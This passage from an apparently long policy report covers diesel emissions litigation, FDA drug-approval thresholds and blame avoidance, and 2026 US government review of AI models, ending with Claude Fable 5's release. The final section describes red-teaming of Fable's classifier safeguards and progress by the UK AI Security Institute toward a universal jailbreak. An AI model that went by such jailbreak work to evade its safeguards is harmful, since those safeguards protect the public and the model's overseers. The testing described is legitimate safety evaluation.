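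### Penalties and prosecutions

The American cases concerned about 590,000 cars, according to European Sources Online, or roughly one in twenty of the number Volkswagen had admitted to worldwide, but they accounted for most of the company's costs. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion on buying back or repairing cars and on reducing pollution. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three crimes and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in penalties. American judges sentenced two of its employees to prison, one for seven years.

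German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018, but trials of individuals took much longer. Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's Audi brand, received a suspended sentence for fraud in 2023 after confessing. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers and sentenced two to prison. The trial of Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive in 2015, began in 2024 but soon stopped because of his health.

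In December 2016 the Commission opened proceedings against Germany, Spain, Luxembourg and Britain because they had approved Volkswagen's cars and then not penalised the company. It also accused the Czech Republic, Greece and Lithuania of having no proper penalties in their law. In 2017 it opened a case against Italy over Fiat. None of these proceedings appears to have ended in a fine for a government, and no KBA official seems to have lost a job over the approvals.

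### The 2023 ruling for buyers

German courts at first compensated buyers only when a manufacturer had deceived them deliberately and in an especially reprehensible way. In May 2020 the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH) found that Volkswagen had done so. Owners of cars with a temperature window had a much weaker case, because the window worked the same way in the laboratory and on the road, and the manufacturer could argue that it had believed the device was legal.

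One such owner had bought a used Mercedes. In his case, C-100/21, the Court of Justice of the EU (2023) ruled that the approval rules protect individual buyers as well as air quality. A buyer relies on the certificate of conformity, and if the car contains an unlawful device, the authorities might stop him driving it. Member states therefore have to let buyers claim compensation from the manufacturer for any loss the device causes.

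In June 2023, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) changed its position and held that a manufacturer that had merely been negligent owed the buyer 5 to 15 per cent of the purchase price. The court assumed that a car is worth less if the authorities might ban it from the road. PwC Deutschland's *Mehr Durchblick beim Thermofenster* (2023) pointed out that the decision would help judges get through their backlog but might also attract new claimants.

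The judge reduces the buyer's damages if the value of the driving he has done plus the car's current value exceeds what the car was really worth when he bought it. Suppose he paid €30,000 and the judge puts the loss at 10 per cent, so the car was really worth €27,000. If the driving and the current value total €25,000, he receives the full €3,000. If they total €28,000, the judge deducts the extra €1,000 and awards €2,000.

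### Can a manufacturer point to its approval?

Manufacturers argued that they could not have been negligent if the KBA had approved the car. European carmakers have no equivalent of preemption, the rule that shields American makers of many approved medical devices, but German law excuses someone who makes an unavoidable mistake about what the law requires. The BGH had suggested that a mistake was unavoidable if the KBA had approved the defeat device in every relevant detail, or would have done so if asked.

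In August 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in another Volkswagen case that approval does not exempt a manufacturer from liability, even if the authority had approved the device itself (*A vehicle manufacturer cannot be exempted from its liability*, 2025). An approval does not necessarily mean the authority agreed with the manufacturer that the device was legal. The court also accepted Germany's 15 per cent limit and its deduction for use, provided the buyer still receives adequate compensation.

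German courts have continued to give the KBA's view some weight. Three days after that ruling, OLG Bamberg (2025), a regional appeal court, cleared a manufacturer whose temperature window the KBA had long accepted. In October a lower court reasoned similarly in LG Passau's *Kein Schadensersatzanspruch des Erwerbers eines Diesel-Fahrzeugs mit Thermofenster* (2025) that a manufacturer is not negligent if the KBA also thought its cars complied.

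Germany's highest civil court has made this defence hard to use. In February the BGH (2026) overturned a ruling in favour of the maker of an Audi. It said the law presumes fault, and the manufacturer must prove that all its legal representatives were mistaken about the device in every relevant detail. At the end of March the BGH (2026) overturned a judgment that had excused Mercedes partly because the KBA had not objected to its emission controls. The KBA's approval can become relevant only after the company has proved the mistake. In a case before OLG München (2026), the manufacturer failed to name the people who had been mistaken or to fully describe the device it said the KBA had approved. The court put the loss at 10 per cent of the price.

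The BGH still lets manufacturers rely on approval as a defence more than the EU ruling seems to allow. Its approach may be defensible if judges treat approval only as evidence of whether an honest company could have known better. The difference may be small in practice, because a manufacturer that never told the KBA how its device worked cannot show that the KBA approved the details.

### The English group trial

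English courts took a narrower view of what the law had banned. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that about 1.6 million people have sued carmakers in London, and that the first trial on liability covered 20 sample vehicles made by Mercedes, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. On 10 July 2026 Judge Sara Cockerill rejected most of the allegations.

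According to the summary of the High Court's judgment in *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the judge held that a defeat device must sense the test and have the purpose of making the emissions controls work better during it. It was not enough that the controls worked less well on the road. She found against a coolant temperature device in some Mercedes cars and a fuel-injection strategy in some older Peugeots and Citroëns. Under a broader definition, she would have found unlawful devices in cars from all the lead manufacturers.

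The EU's judges had defined defeat devices more broadly, ruling in 2022 that a temperature window counted as one if it weakened the emissions controls in normal European driving conditions. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants, complained that Cockerill had used Britain's freedom after Brexit to depart from several EU rulings. The same engine software can therefore entitle a buyer to money in Germany but not in England, although both countries accepted the same type approval when the car was new.

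Cockerill did side with the claimants on one point that matters for later cases, agreeing that buyers can sue for breaches of the emissions rules. In October she refused them permission to appeal, though they could still ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reported that Mercedes told the court in November that it owed nothing, even for the unlawful devices, because drivers had lost no money.

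### Attempts to make Germany pay

Some buyers also sued the German state. EU law can make a government liable for breaking an EU rule that gives people rights, but only if the breach is serious enough and directly causes the loss. The plaintiff in the BGH's *Unionsrechtliche Staatshaftung* (2022) had bought a used Audi in 2014 for €35,440. He argued that the KBA had wrongly approved the car and that Germany had failed to set penalties that would deter cheating.

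The judges assumed for the sake of argument that Germany had broken EU law, but rejected the claim. They held that the approval rules protected the buyer's interest in being able to register and drive the car, which he was still driving, but did not protect him from a purchase he regretted. They added that if manufacturers did not owe buyers that protection, the KBA, which acted mainly in the public interest and had less to do with the sale, could hardly owe it.

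The EU court's 2023 decision removed part of this reasoning, because manufacturers now owed buyers that protection. Another owner therefore brought a claim against the KBA. According to KPMG Law (2024), which represented the KBA, courts in Flensburg and Schleswig held that the rules still did not oblige it to protect people from unwanted purchases, and that the risk of a driving ban was remote more than eight years after the owner had bought the car. He withdrew his appeal.

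It is arguably reasonable to treat the manufacturer and the KBA differently, because the manufacturer gives the buyer a certificate and takes the money, while the KBA does neither. But this leaves the KBA with almost no financial reason to check carefully. Even a buyer who overcame this obstacle would have to show that the breach was serious. In a case described by OLG Bremen, a lower court saw no such breach in the KBA's approval of a software update, and no sign that its staff had knowingly approved an illegal device at buyers' expense.

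Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental organisation, had more success by asking a court to annul an approval instead of seeking money. After the scandal, the KBA had approved Volkswagen's software update for cars with the cheating software. The update removed the test recognition but contained a temperature window. Deutsche Umwelthilfe challenged the approval of the version for one Golf model, and in February 2023 the Schleswig-Holsteinisches Verwaltungsgericht (2023) found it unlawful. The KBA and Volkswagen appealed and lost. The group could sue only because the EU court had ruled in 2022 that environmental organisations must be able to challenge such approvals. This kind of lawsuit works well for pollution because nobody has to prove that a particular car made them ill.

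### Regulation 2018/858

The EU rewrote its approval system in Regulation 2018/858, which took effect in September 2020. Manufacturers still choose which national authority approves their cars, but several checks now follow the approval.

- Each member state must test cars already on the market, at a rate of at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles it registered the year before. A country that registers 2.8 million has to carry out 70.
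- The Commission can test cars itself and order a recall across the EU, even if the authority that approved them disagrees.
- It can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle, unless a member state has already punished the same breach. For 100,000 cars, the maximum would be €3 billion.
- The Commission also reviews how national authorities do their work.

The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament welcomed the Commission's new duty to check on member states but called the law an insufficient response to the scandal, because the group had wanted independent oversight at EU level. The Commission can fine carmakers under the regulation but does not appear to have done so yet. In a 2019 briefing on the reforms, the European Court of Auditors described the new powers but did not assess whether they had solved the problem.

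There is better evidence that the KBA became stricter, at least for a time. It ordered Volkswagen to recall 2.4 million cars in October 2015, and in 2018 it required Mercedes to recall hundreds of thousands more. It has also set up its own test facilities. But its approval of the Golf update suggests that it remained willing to accept manufacturers' explanations for temperature windows.

New diesel cars have become much cleaner, mainly because the test changed. Since September 2017, new types have had to pass a test on ordinary roads as well as a tougher one in the laboratory. The road test at first allowed 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, which was 2.1 times the laboratory limit but far below what many diesels had been emitting. The European Parliament asked for a lower multiple, as the European Commission (2017) acknowledged in its reply.

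The tougher laboratory test became compulsory for all new cars in September 2018, and Volkswagen could not get all its models through it in time. The company parked thousands of unsold cars at Berlin's unfinished airport. The delay cost the company money but did little harm to the public, because buyers could choose another car or keep their old one for a few more months.

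## Drug review at the FDA and how blame shifts a decision

A patient with a fatal illness may die while the FDA reviews a drug that would have worked, so the harm from wrongly withholding approval is easier to see with drugs than with cars or aircraft. Researchers have also studied drug review more than any other approval regime. Since the 1960s, critics have accused the FDA both of approving drugs too readily and of holding them back too long. Blame for harmful approvals has made the agency more cautious, while blame for delays has made it quicker to approve drugs.

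### A threshold for approval

Suppose a new drug is either safe or harmful, and the certifier cannot be sure which. Let p be the probability that it is harmful. Approving a safe drug brings a benefit B, approving a harmful one causes a harm H, and refusing does neither. On average, approval gains (1 − p) × B and loses p × H. The gain is larger, and approval is the right decision, when

p < B / (B + H).

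If B is 10 and H is 90, the limit is 10 per cent, so the certifier should approve a drug with a 9 per cent chance of being harmful and refuse one with an 11 per cent chance.

An official who expects to be blamed weighs the harm and the benefit differently. If people blame a false approval five times as heavily as a false refusal, the official counts the harm of 90 as 450, and the limit falls to 10/460, or about 2.2 per cent. If they blame a false refusal five times as heavily, the official counts the benefit of 10 as 50, and the limit rises to 50/140, or about 36 per cent.

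Both distortions hurt the public. The over-cautious official refuses a drug with a 5 per cent chance of being harmful, even though it has an average net benefit of 5 units (0.95 × 10 minus 0.05 × 90). The over-lenient official approves a drug with a 25 per cent chance of being harmful, even though it has an average net loss of 15 units.

The limit depends only on the ratio between the two kinds of blame. If people blamed both mistakes twice as heavily, the limit would stay at 10 per cent, and officials would have more reason to study each application carefully. Holding a certifier to account makes it too cautious only if people notice one kind of mistake much more than the other.

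Real certifiers can also ask for more data before deciding. Suppose another trial would settle whether the drug is safe, but the delay would lose a tenth of the benefit. If p is 8 per cent, approving at once is worth 2 units on average and waiting is worth 8.3, so the certifier should wait even though the drug is under the limit. If p is 1 per cent, approving at once is worth 9 units and waiting 8.9, so the certifier should approve at once. An official who fears blame for a false approval may ask for the trial anyway, and will look diligent for doing so.

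Certifiers can also approve a drug on condition that the company finishes a trial afterwards, or withdraw it if it proves harmful. If quick withdrawal cut the harm from 90 to 30, the limit would rise from 10 to 25 per cent. But this works only if the certifier withdraws harmful drugs quickly, and the French agency left Mediator on sale for ten years after it should have acted.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

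Under a 1938 American law, a company could start selling a new drug unless the FDA rejected its application within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept thalidomide off the market because she thought the evidence for its safety was inadequate. But the law barely controlled experimental use. *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Seidman's 1977 article on drug regulation, reports that doctors had received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and given them to about 20,000 Americans. Ten babies were born with deformities to women who had taken these tablets early in pregnancy. Seidman believes the country escaped a larger disaster partly through luck.

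President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and Congress passed the 1962 law, which required trials of effectiveness and made companies wait for the FDA's approval before selling a drug. The paperwork grew. Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and more than 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. The number of new drugs reaching the American market fell from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to about 17 a year in the late 1960s.

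Officials had good reason to think that refusing a drug was safer for them than approving it. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said that Congress had held so many hearings to criticise approvals that the agency had not tried to count them. He could not find one hearing on a failure to approve a drug. Schmidt had an interest in complaining about Congress, but if he was right, the imbalance was far greater than five to one. A congressional aide told Seidman that hearings were pointless without press coverage, and an injured patient is more newsworthy than an unapproved drug.

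### Peltzman's estimate and his critics

In a 1973 paper, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure whether the 1962 law had done more good than harm. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs, doctors would have learned from experience and prescribed them less. He compared demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference. He concluded that doctors had wasted little money on ineffective drugs, so the law had little waste to prevent.

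He then estimated what the law had cost. Initial demand for new drugs was lower after 1962, which he attributed to limits on what companies could tell doctors. Fewer new drugs appeared, and existing ones faced less competition. According to Seidman's summary, consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but lost $300–400 million from the reduced flow of drugs and information and about $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was $250–350 million a year.

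Peltzman was much less certain about safety. He thought the law had so far neither prevented much harm nor delayed any extraordinary treatment. But he suggested patients would be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster access to major advances.

At Senator Gaylord Nelson's hearings in 1973, the FDA attacked these findings. The agency pointed out that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962. Peltzman had allowed for this by relating the number of new drugs to growth in demand, and had found that the relationship changed after the law passed. The FDA also argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed steady for 22 years. Peltzman later replied that the agency's definition of "important" was subjective, and that an unpublished version of the same list showed a significant change.

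Nelson's best objection was that a drug can sell well without being useful. He cited one that doctors often prescribed, although most experts thought they should hardly ever use it. This weakens Peltzman's estimate considerably, because he assumed that doctors would discover which drugs did not work. A doctor who sees a patient recover can't easily tell whether the drug was responsible. Economists also questioned the method. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, in the journal that had carried Peltzman's paper.

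Senator Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans could not get. Peltzman refused, since he was not a pharmacologist and his figures included drugs that companies had never developed. Nelson told him that his study was "totally useless". That was unfair, because nobody can name a drug that does not exist, but it shows how hard it is to blame an agency for a drug's absence.

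The pharmacologist William Wardell compared medicines introduced in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971, and found that Britain had gained more from its earlier access to effective drugs than it had lost through side effects. His examples included practolol and oxprenolol, two heart drugs that suited some patients with asthma better than propranolol, the only similar drug on the American market. Practolol later turned out to damage some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. American caution had protected patients in the United States from that harm.

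Even so, Wardell was right that the FDA had been holding up heart drugs. Staff told Seidman that one official who could block these drugs had distrusted the companies and thought there were already enough drugs. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Managers began removing bottlenecks in 1970, and by 1974 Wardell himself was telling Congress that the agency had improved markedly. Criticism of delay was more effective when it included a list of drugs. An FDA official called Wardell's work important but dismissed economic analysis as "kind of ridiculous."

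### AIDS and the influence of patient groups

AIDS patients knew which drugs they were waiting for, and this gave the FDA a stronger reason to worry about wrongly refusing drugs. In October 1988, more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside its headquarters, according to Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. The article, which argues against drug-style approval of AI models, says the FDA denied these patients a chance of survival for too long.

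The FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in March 1987, less than four months after receiving the application. The main trial had ended early because 19 patients taking a placebo had died, compared with one taking AZT. The protesters also wanted access to drugs that were still in trials. The FDA had begun to widen access to these in 1987, before the protest, and within days of the protest it issued rules to speed up the development of drugs for life-threatening illnesses. In 1992 it created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, while it completes further trials.

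In a 2002 study of 450 drugs the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, found that the agency decided faster when the disease a drug treated received more media coverage and when the richest organisation representing its patients had more money. Some of this may reflect medical urgency rather than pressure from patients, since a deadly disease tends to attract both reporters and donations. But if organised patients do get faster decisions, people with an obscure disease and no rich charity probably wait longer for drugs that are just as good.

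In his 2010 book *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter explains the FDA's behaviour mainly through its reputation. He argues that the agency's influence depends on doctors, companies, patients and politicians believing that it is competent and protects the public. A bad approval threatens that belief, and withdrawing the drug does not change the fact that the FDA approved it.

Reputation also gives the agency power over companies. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) notes that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a very profitable company has to consider how the FDA will treat its next application. Officials therefore have more than a selfish reason to protect the agency's reputation, since companies might take a discredited FDA less seriously. But patients do not benefit when the agency turns down a good drug to avoid embarrassment.

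### Review deadlines and Vioxx

In 1992, Congress made delays at the FDA easier to see by passing the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Under the Act, companies pay the FDA to review their drugs, and the agency uses the money to hire reviewers and promises to decide by a target date, so anyone can see when it is late. By 2008 it was aiming to decide on 90 per cent of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

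The fees gave companies some leverage too. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) accepts that the fees fund reviews properly, but objects that the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies it regulates.

In 2008 Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined whether deadlines led to worse decisions. They used records of new drugs approved between 1950 and 2005 and found that after 1992 approvals bunched just before the deadlines. They then compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. The deadline group had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the most serious type of warning.

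These figures rest on very few withdrawals, and the true withdrawal ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to about 28. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that correcting them weakened the result. Carpenter's team revised its figures but stood by its conclusion. The evidence from bunching that deadlines changed the timing of decisions is stronger than the evidence from withdrawals that deadlines made drugs more dangerous. Difficult applications may also take longest to review, so the drugs that reach the deadline could be riskier even if nobody rushed.

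According to *News Briefs*, a summary for clinicians, the painkiller Vioxx is the best-known drug in the deadline group, which also includes the diabetes drug Rezulin and the cholesterol drug Baycol. The FDA gave Vioxx a six-month priority review and approved it in May 1999. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004 after a trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A team led by FDA scientist David Graham estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

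A longer review might not have prevented this, because the early trials were not designed to detect heart attacks. The FDA's decisions after approval are harder to defend. By 2000 a large trial had found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on an older painkiller. Merck argued that the older drug protected the heart. The FDA had no power to overrule the company, and it did not add the finding to the label until April 2002, after long negotiations. More generally, the AI Now Institute argues that the FDA's influence over a company drops sharply once a product is on the market.

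Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, and the FDA paid nothing. Graham and several senators accused the agency of protecting the drug, and in 2007 Congress gave it the power to order safety studies and label changes after approval. The FDA approved 36 new drugs in 2004 and 18 in 2007. Some observers saw the drop as a return to caution, though the number of approvals also depends on how many good drugs companies submit.

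### Different thresholds for different diseases

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, argued that whether the FDA is too strict or too lenient depends on the disease, whereas its critics usually argue about the question in general. They focused on the standard statistical test a drug must pass, which gives an ineffective drug a 2.5 per cent chance of passing by luck. This chance differs from p in the earlier calculation, which was the probability that a drug is harmful given all the evidence. But a certifier that tolerates a higher p can also accept a weaker test.

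In their model, a drug either works or has side effects and no benefit, and both are equally likely before the trial. Approving a useless drug harms each patient by 0.07 on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death), based on national figures for harm from medical treatment. The harm to each patient from rejecting a good drug equals the severity of the disease, which the economists calculated from deaths and disability. A larger trial makes errors less likely but delays a good drug and exposes more people to a bad one. For each disease, they looked for the trial size and pass mark that would do the least harm overall.

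| Disease | Americans affected | Severity | Best chance of passing an ineffective drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23,000 | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 78,000 | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 290,000 | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5.1 million | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 1.2 million | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 23.7 million | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 3.7 million | 0.05 | 1.2% |

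The standard 2.5 per cent limit on the chance of approving a useless drug was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases studied and too lenient for the other five, which included diabetes and breast cancer. For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a good drug harms a patient ten times as much as approving a useless one, so under the model many more useless drugs would be approved. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), puts the best limit at 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

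The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, particularly that half of all drugs entering the trial work. If so, about 22 per cent of drugs approved under the pancreatic cancer standard of 27.9 per cent would be useless. If only one in ten worked, that figure would rise to about 72 per cent, and the model's optimal standard would be stricter. The model also assumes that every drug's side effects are equally bad. In practice the FDA uses judgement as well as a statistical cut-off, so it may already be more lenient with drugs for deadly diseases than its cut-off alone would imply.

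An easier test might also attract worse drugs. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) models a company that knows more about its drug than the FDA does and must decide whether to pay for a trial. It puts the cost of final-stage trials at $50 million. A company that knows its drug is useless has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing one test, so it would gain from trying only if approval were worth more than $2 billion. If the chance were 27.9 per cent, approval would need to be worth only about $180 million. The model leaves out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers who refuse to pay for weak drugs, all of which discourage companies from testing drugs they know are useless. But Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that easier tests wouldn't change the mix of drugs, so they probably overstated the benefits of easier tests.

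### Avoiding the blame

Officials can respond to blame by approving more drugs or fewer, but they can also shift the blame to somebody else. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Their tactics, he wrote, include keeping an issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing the decision to someone else and joining whichever side is winning.

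Christopher Hood, a British political scientist, applied similar ideas to public organisations in his 2011 book *The Blame Game*. He distinguished between managing how a decision looks, moving formal responsibility to another body, and choosing ways of working that leave nobody exposed to blame. In the third approach, officials can follow a written procedure exactly, decide in a group, leave the choice to the individual user or avoid the activity. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) separate tactics that officials adopt before anything goes wrong from those they use once people blame them.

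Most of these tactics appear in drug review. In the 1970s the FDA set up many more committees of outside experts, and an official told Seidman that the purpose was partly "broadening responsibility". Requiring thousands of pages of documents gives reviewers something to cite in their defense if a drug causes harm. A warning on the label leaves the doctor and patient to decide whether to take the risk. Requesting another study delays the decision, and the French agency similarly delayed acting on Mediator.

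These practices are often sensible. Outside experts catch mistakes, labels inform doctors, and procedures stop officials from favouring particular companies. An advisory committee can both improve a decision and protect the officials who made it, so outsiders cannot easily tell why an agency consulted one. Consulting experts on controversial drugs but not on equally difficult ones that get little public attention is a better sign of blame avoidance than consultation alone.

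Publishing more information may not help. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* describes a study by Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen in which elected officials became more willing to hold managers responsible after seeing performance data, but only when the data showed poor results. An agency that published its error rates could therefore expect criticism for bad figures and little credit for good ones. Avoiding blame may also be less useful than officials think. Miller and Reeves's *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (2022) found in survey experiments that elected leaders who accepted blame during a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it. The experiments did not cover appointed officials, who may lose their jobs whatever the public thinks of them.

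### Rejections and reversals in 2025 and 2026

The FDA recently became stricter and more lenient at the same time. BioSpace's *Deep dive* (2026) reports that the agency lost about 3,500 staff in 2025 and that five people led its drug centre that year. It also describes late decisions and rejections that surprised companies. Meanwhile, the agency's head, Marty Makary, introduced vouchers for very fast reviews. By 1 April 2026, the agency had awarded them to 18 products, approved five of these and rejected one, according to AgencyIQ's *Policy and promises*. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) summarises February news reports that the agency planned to offer reviewers bonuses for speed.

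That month Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran the centre for vaccines and other biological products, also announced that the FDA would normally require one main clinical trial instead of two, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. If an ineffective drug has a one-in-40 chance of passing each trial, it has a one-in-1,600 chance of passing two. The campaign group Public Citizen complained that the two men had cited no evidence for the surge in drug development they predicted. The change is smaller than it sounds, because Congress had allowed approval based on one trial since 1997 and the FDA still wants other evidence to support the trial's results.

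Top officials were also taking more decisions themselves. Meetings of the FDA's expert advisory committees fell by 65 per cent between 2024 and 2025 (Genetic Literacy Project, *FDA’s expedited drug reviews are hailed in some quarters*, 2026). In February 2026 Prasad reportedly overruled his staff and refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine. The agency reversed this within eight days, after Makary spoke to President Trump (BioSpace, *FDA’s Circle of Trust Is Shrinking, Making Many Decisions Feel Like ‘Fiat’*). According to a later internal memo, Tracy Beth Høeg, a former acting head of the drug centre, overruled career scientists to block an approval for the diabetes drug Tzield without documenting her evidence (BioCentury, *Memo details Høeg’s role in blocking Tzield approval*, 2026).

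These officials were easy to blame without the support of a committee or their own staff, and this time critics blamed them for refusing drugs. The most prominent dispute was over RP1, Replimune's modified virus for treating advanced melanoma, which the FDA rejected twice within a year. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board, which said it spoke for "desperately ill patients", attacked Prasad for the rejections. Makary complained of a "smear campaign" against his deputy, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA’s Makary Says Agency Is Facing a Media ‘Smear Campaign’* (2026).

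Makary also said that he stood by the agency's scientists and that three independent teams had reached the same conclusion about RP1. The editorial board called this false, saying that the first team had recommended approval and that Prasad had overruled it (quoted in Raw Story's *'That's false'*). If so, Makary was shifting responsibility to staff who had disagreed with the decision.

The FDA soon changed course. From March to early June it approved, revived or reopened at least seven treatments that had suffered setbacks under Makary, according to BioCentury's *FDA reviving drugs derailed under Makary and Prasad* (2026). Makary resigned, and an acting commissioner took over in May. He had also faced criticism over how he ran the agency, so his departure was not necessarily a punishment for the rejections.

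New leaders could reverse these decisions at little risk to themselves because their predecessors had made the original refusals. For RP1, they also had the support of an advisory committee, which disputed the arguments of FDA scientists (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*) and voted 10 to 3 that the results of Replimune's mid-stage trial were clinically meaningful (Carey, *Replimune’s RP-1 for melanoma wins over FDA adcom*). On 6 August, the FDA (2026) announced accelerated approval of the drug.

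This episode fits the threshold calculation, since the FDA made a more lenient decision after facing heavier blame for refusing a drug. It does not show whether the first rejections or the later approval was right. The scientific dispute was real, and accelerated approval leaves some of the uncertainty to later trials. If RP1 proves disappointing, patients will have lost time and money on it, and the same officials may be blamed for approving it.

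A short-term FDA leader can take credit for approving a drug and leave before the safety data arrive. Sara Brenner became the next acting commissioner in December, and some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term, according to Gardner (2026) in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency also had more than 1,000 vacancies in November. Vacancies can delay a drug without any official having refused it.

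That month the FDA also shelved the voucher programme and appeared to stop publishing its rejection letters (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). These letters explain why the agency turned down a company's drug. When they are public, patients and doctors can see which drugs they are missing and judge whether the reasons are good. If the FDA keeps them private, the public will hear about rejections mainly from the companies, which have little reason to describe their own drugs' weaknesses.

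## Claude Fable 5 and US government review of AI models in 2026

No American law requires a company to get approval before it releases an AI model. But in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to withdraw its newest model three days after release. The government let the model return about two and a half weeks later with an extra safeguard, and the Commerce Secretary announced that his office had worked with the company to "approve" it. In practice, officials were certifying the model, without the published standards and formal appeals that drug companies can usually expect from the FDA.

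### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It deals mainly with the risk from AI models that can find flaws in software. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding such flaws that the company gave it only to selected defenders of important computer systems, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

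Under Section 3(a), officials must develop classified benchmarks for how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under Section 3(b), officials must design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, and help choose those partners, who get the model before the public does. According to Gizmodo, an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

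Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Section 5(c) provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, so neither a developer wanting an answer within 30 days nor a member of the public wanting a test can use the order to demand one.

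The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified gaps in the order, which does not define a covered frontier model and relies on existing budgets. It said the government could miss a dangerous model if its developer declined to take part or if 30 days were too short to find the problem. Storing sensitive details about models on federal systems could also attract attackers.

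### The testing centre's reduced role

The government already tested AI models through CAISI, the Commerce Department centre now called CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre runs unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assesses foreign models, and helps to write voluntary standards.

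The order gave the leading role to the Treasury and the security agencies and required them only to consult the Commerce Department. Gizmodo reported that some officials thought this handed CAISI's work to a new group. The centre was already weak. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that in April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days.

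Days after Trump signed the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to reverse this (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). NIST has still listed later CAISI work on two Chinese models and a joint exercise with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), but apparently no report on Fable 5.

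### The release and withdrawal of Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic intended Fable for the public and Mythos, which has fewer restrictions, for Glasswing members. Fable relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

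In the weeks before the launch, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break these safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would let a user use the model as if it had no safeguards, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government the release date several times and that nobody had objected.

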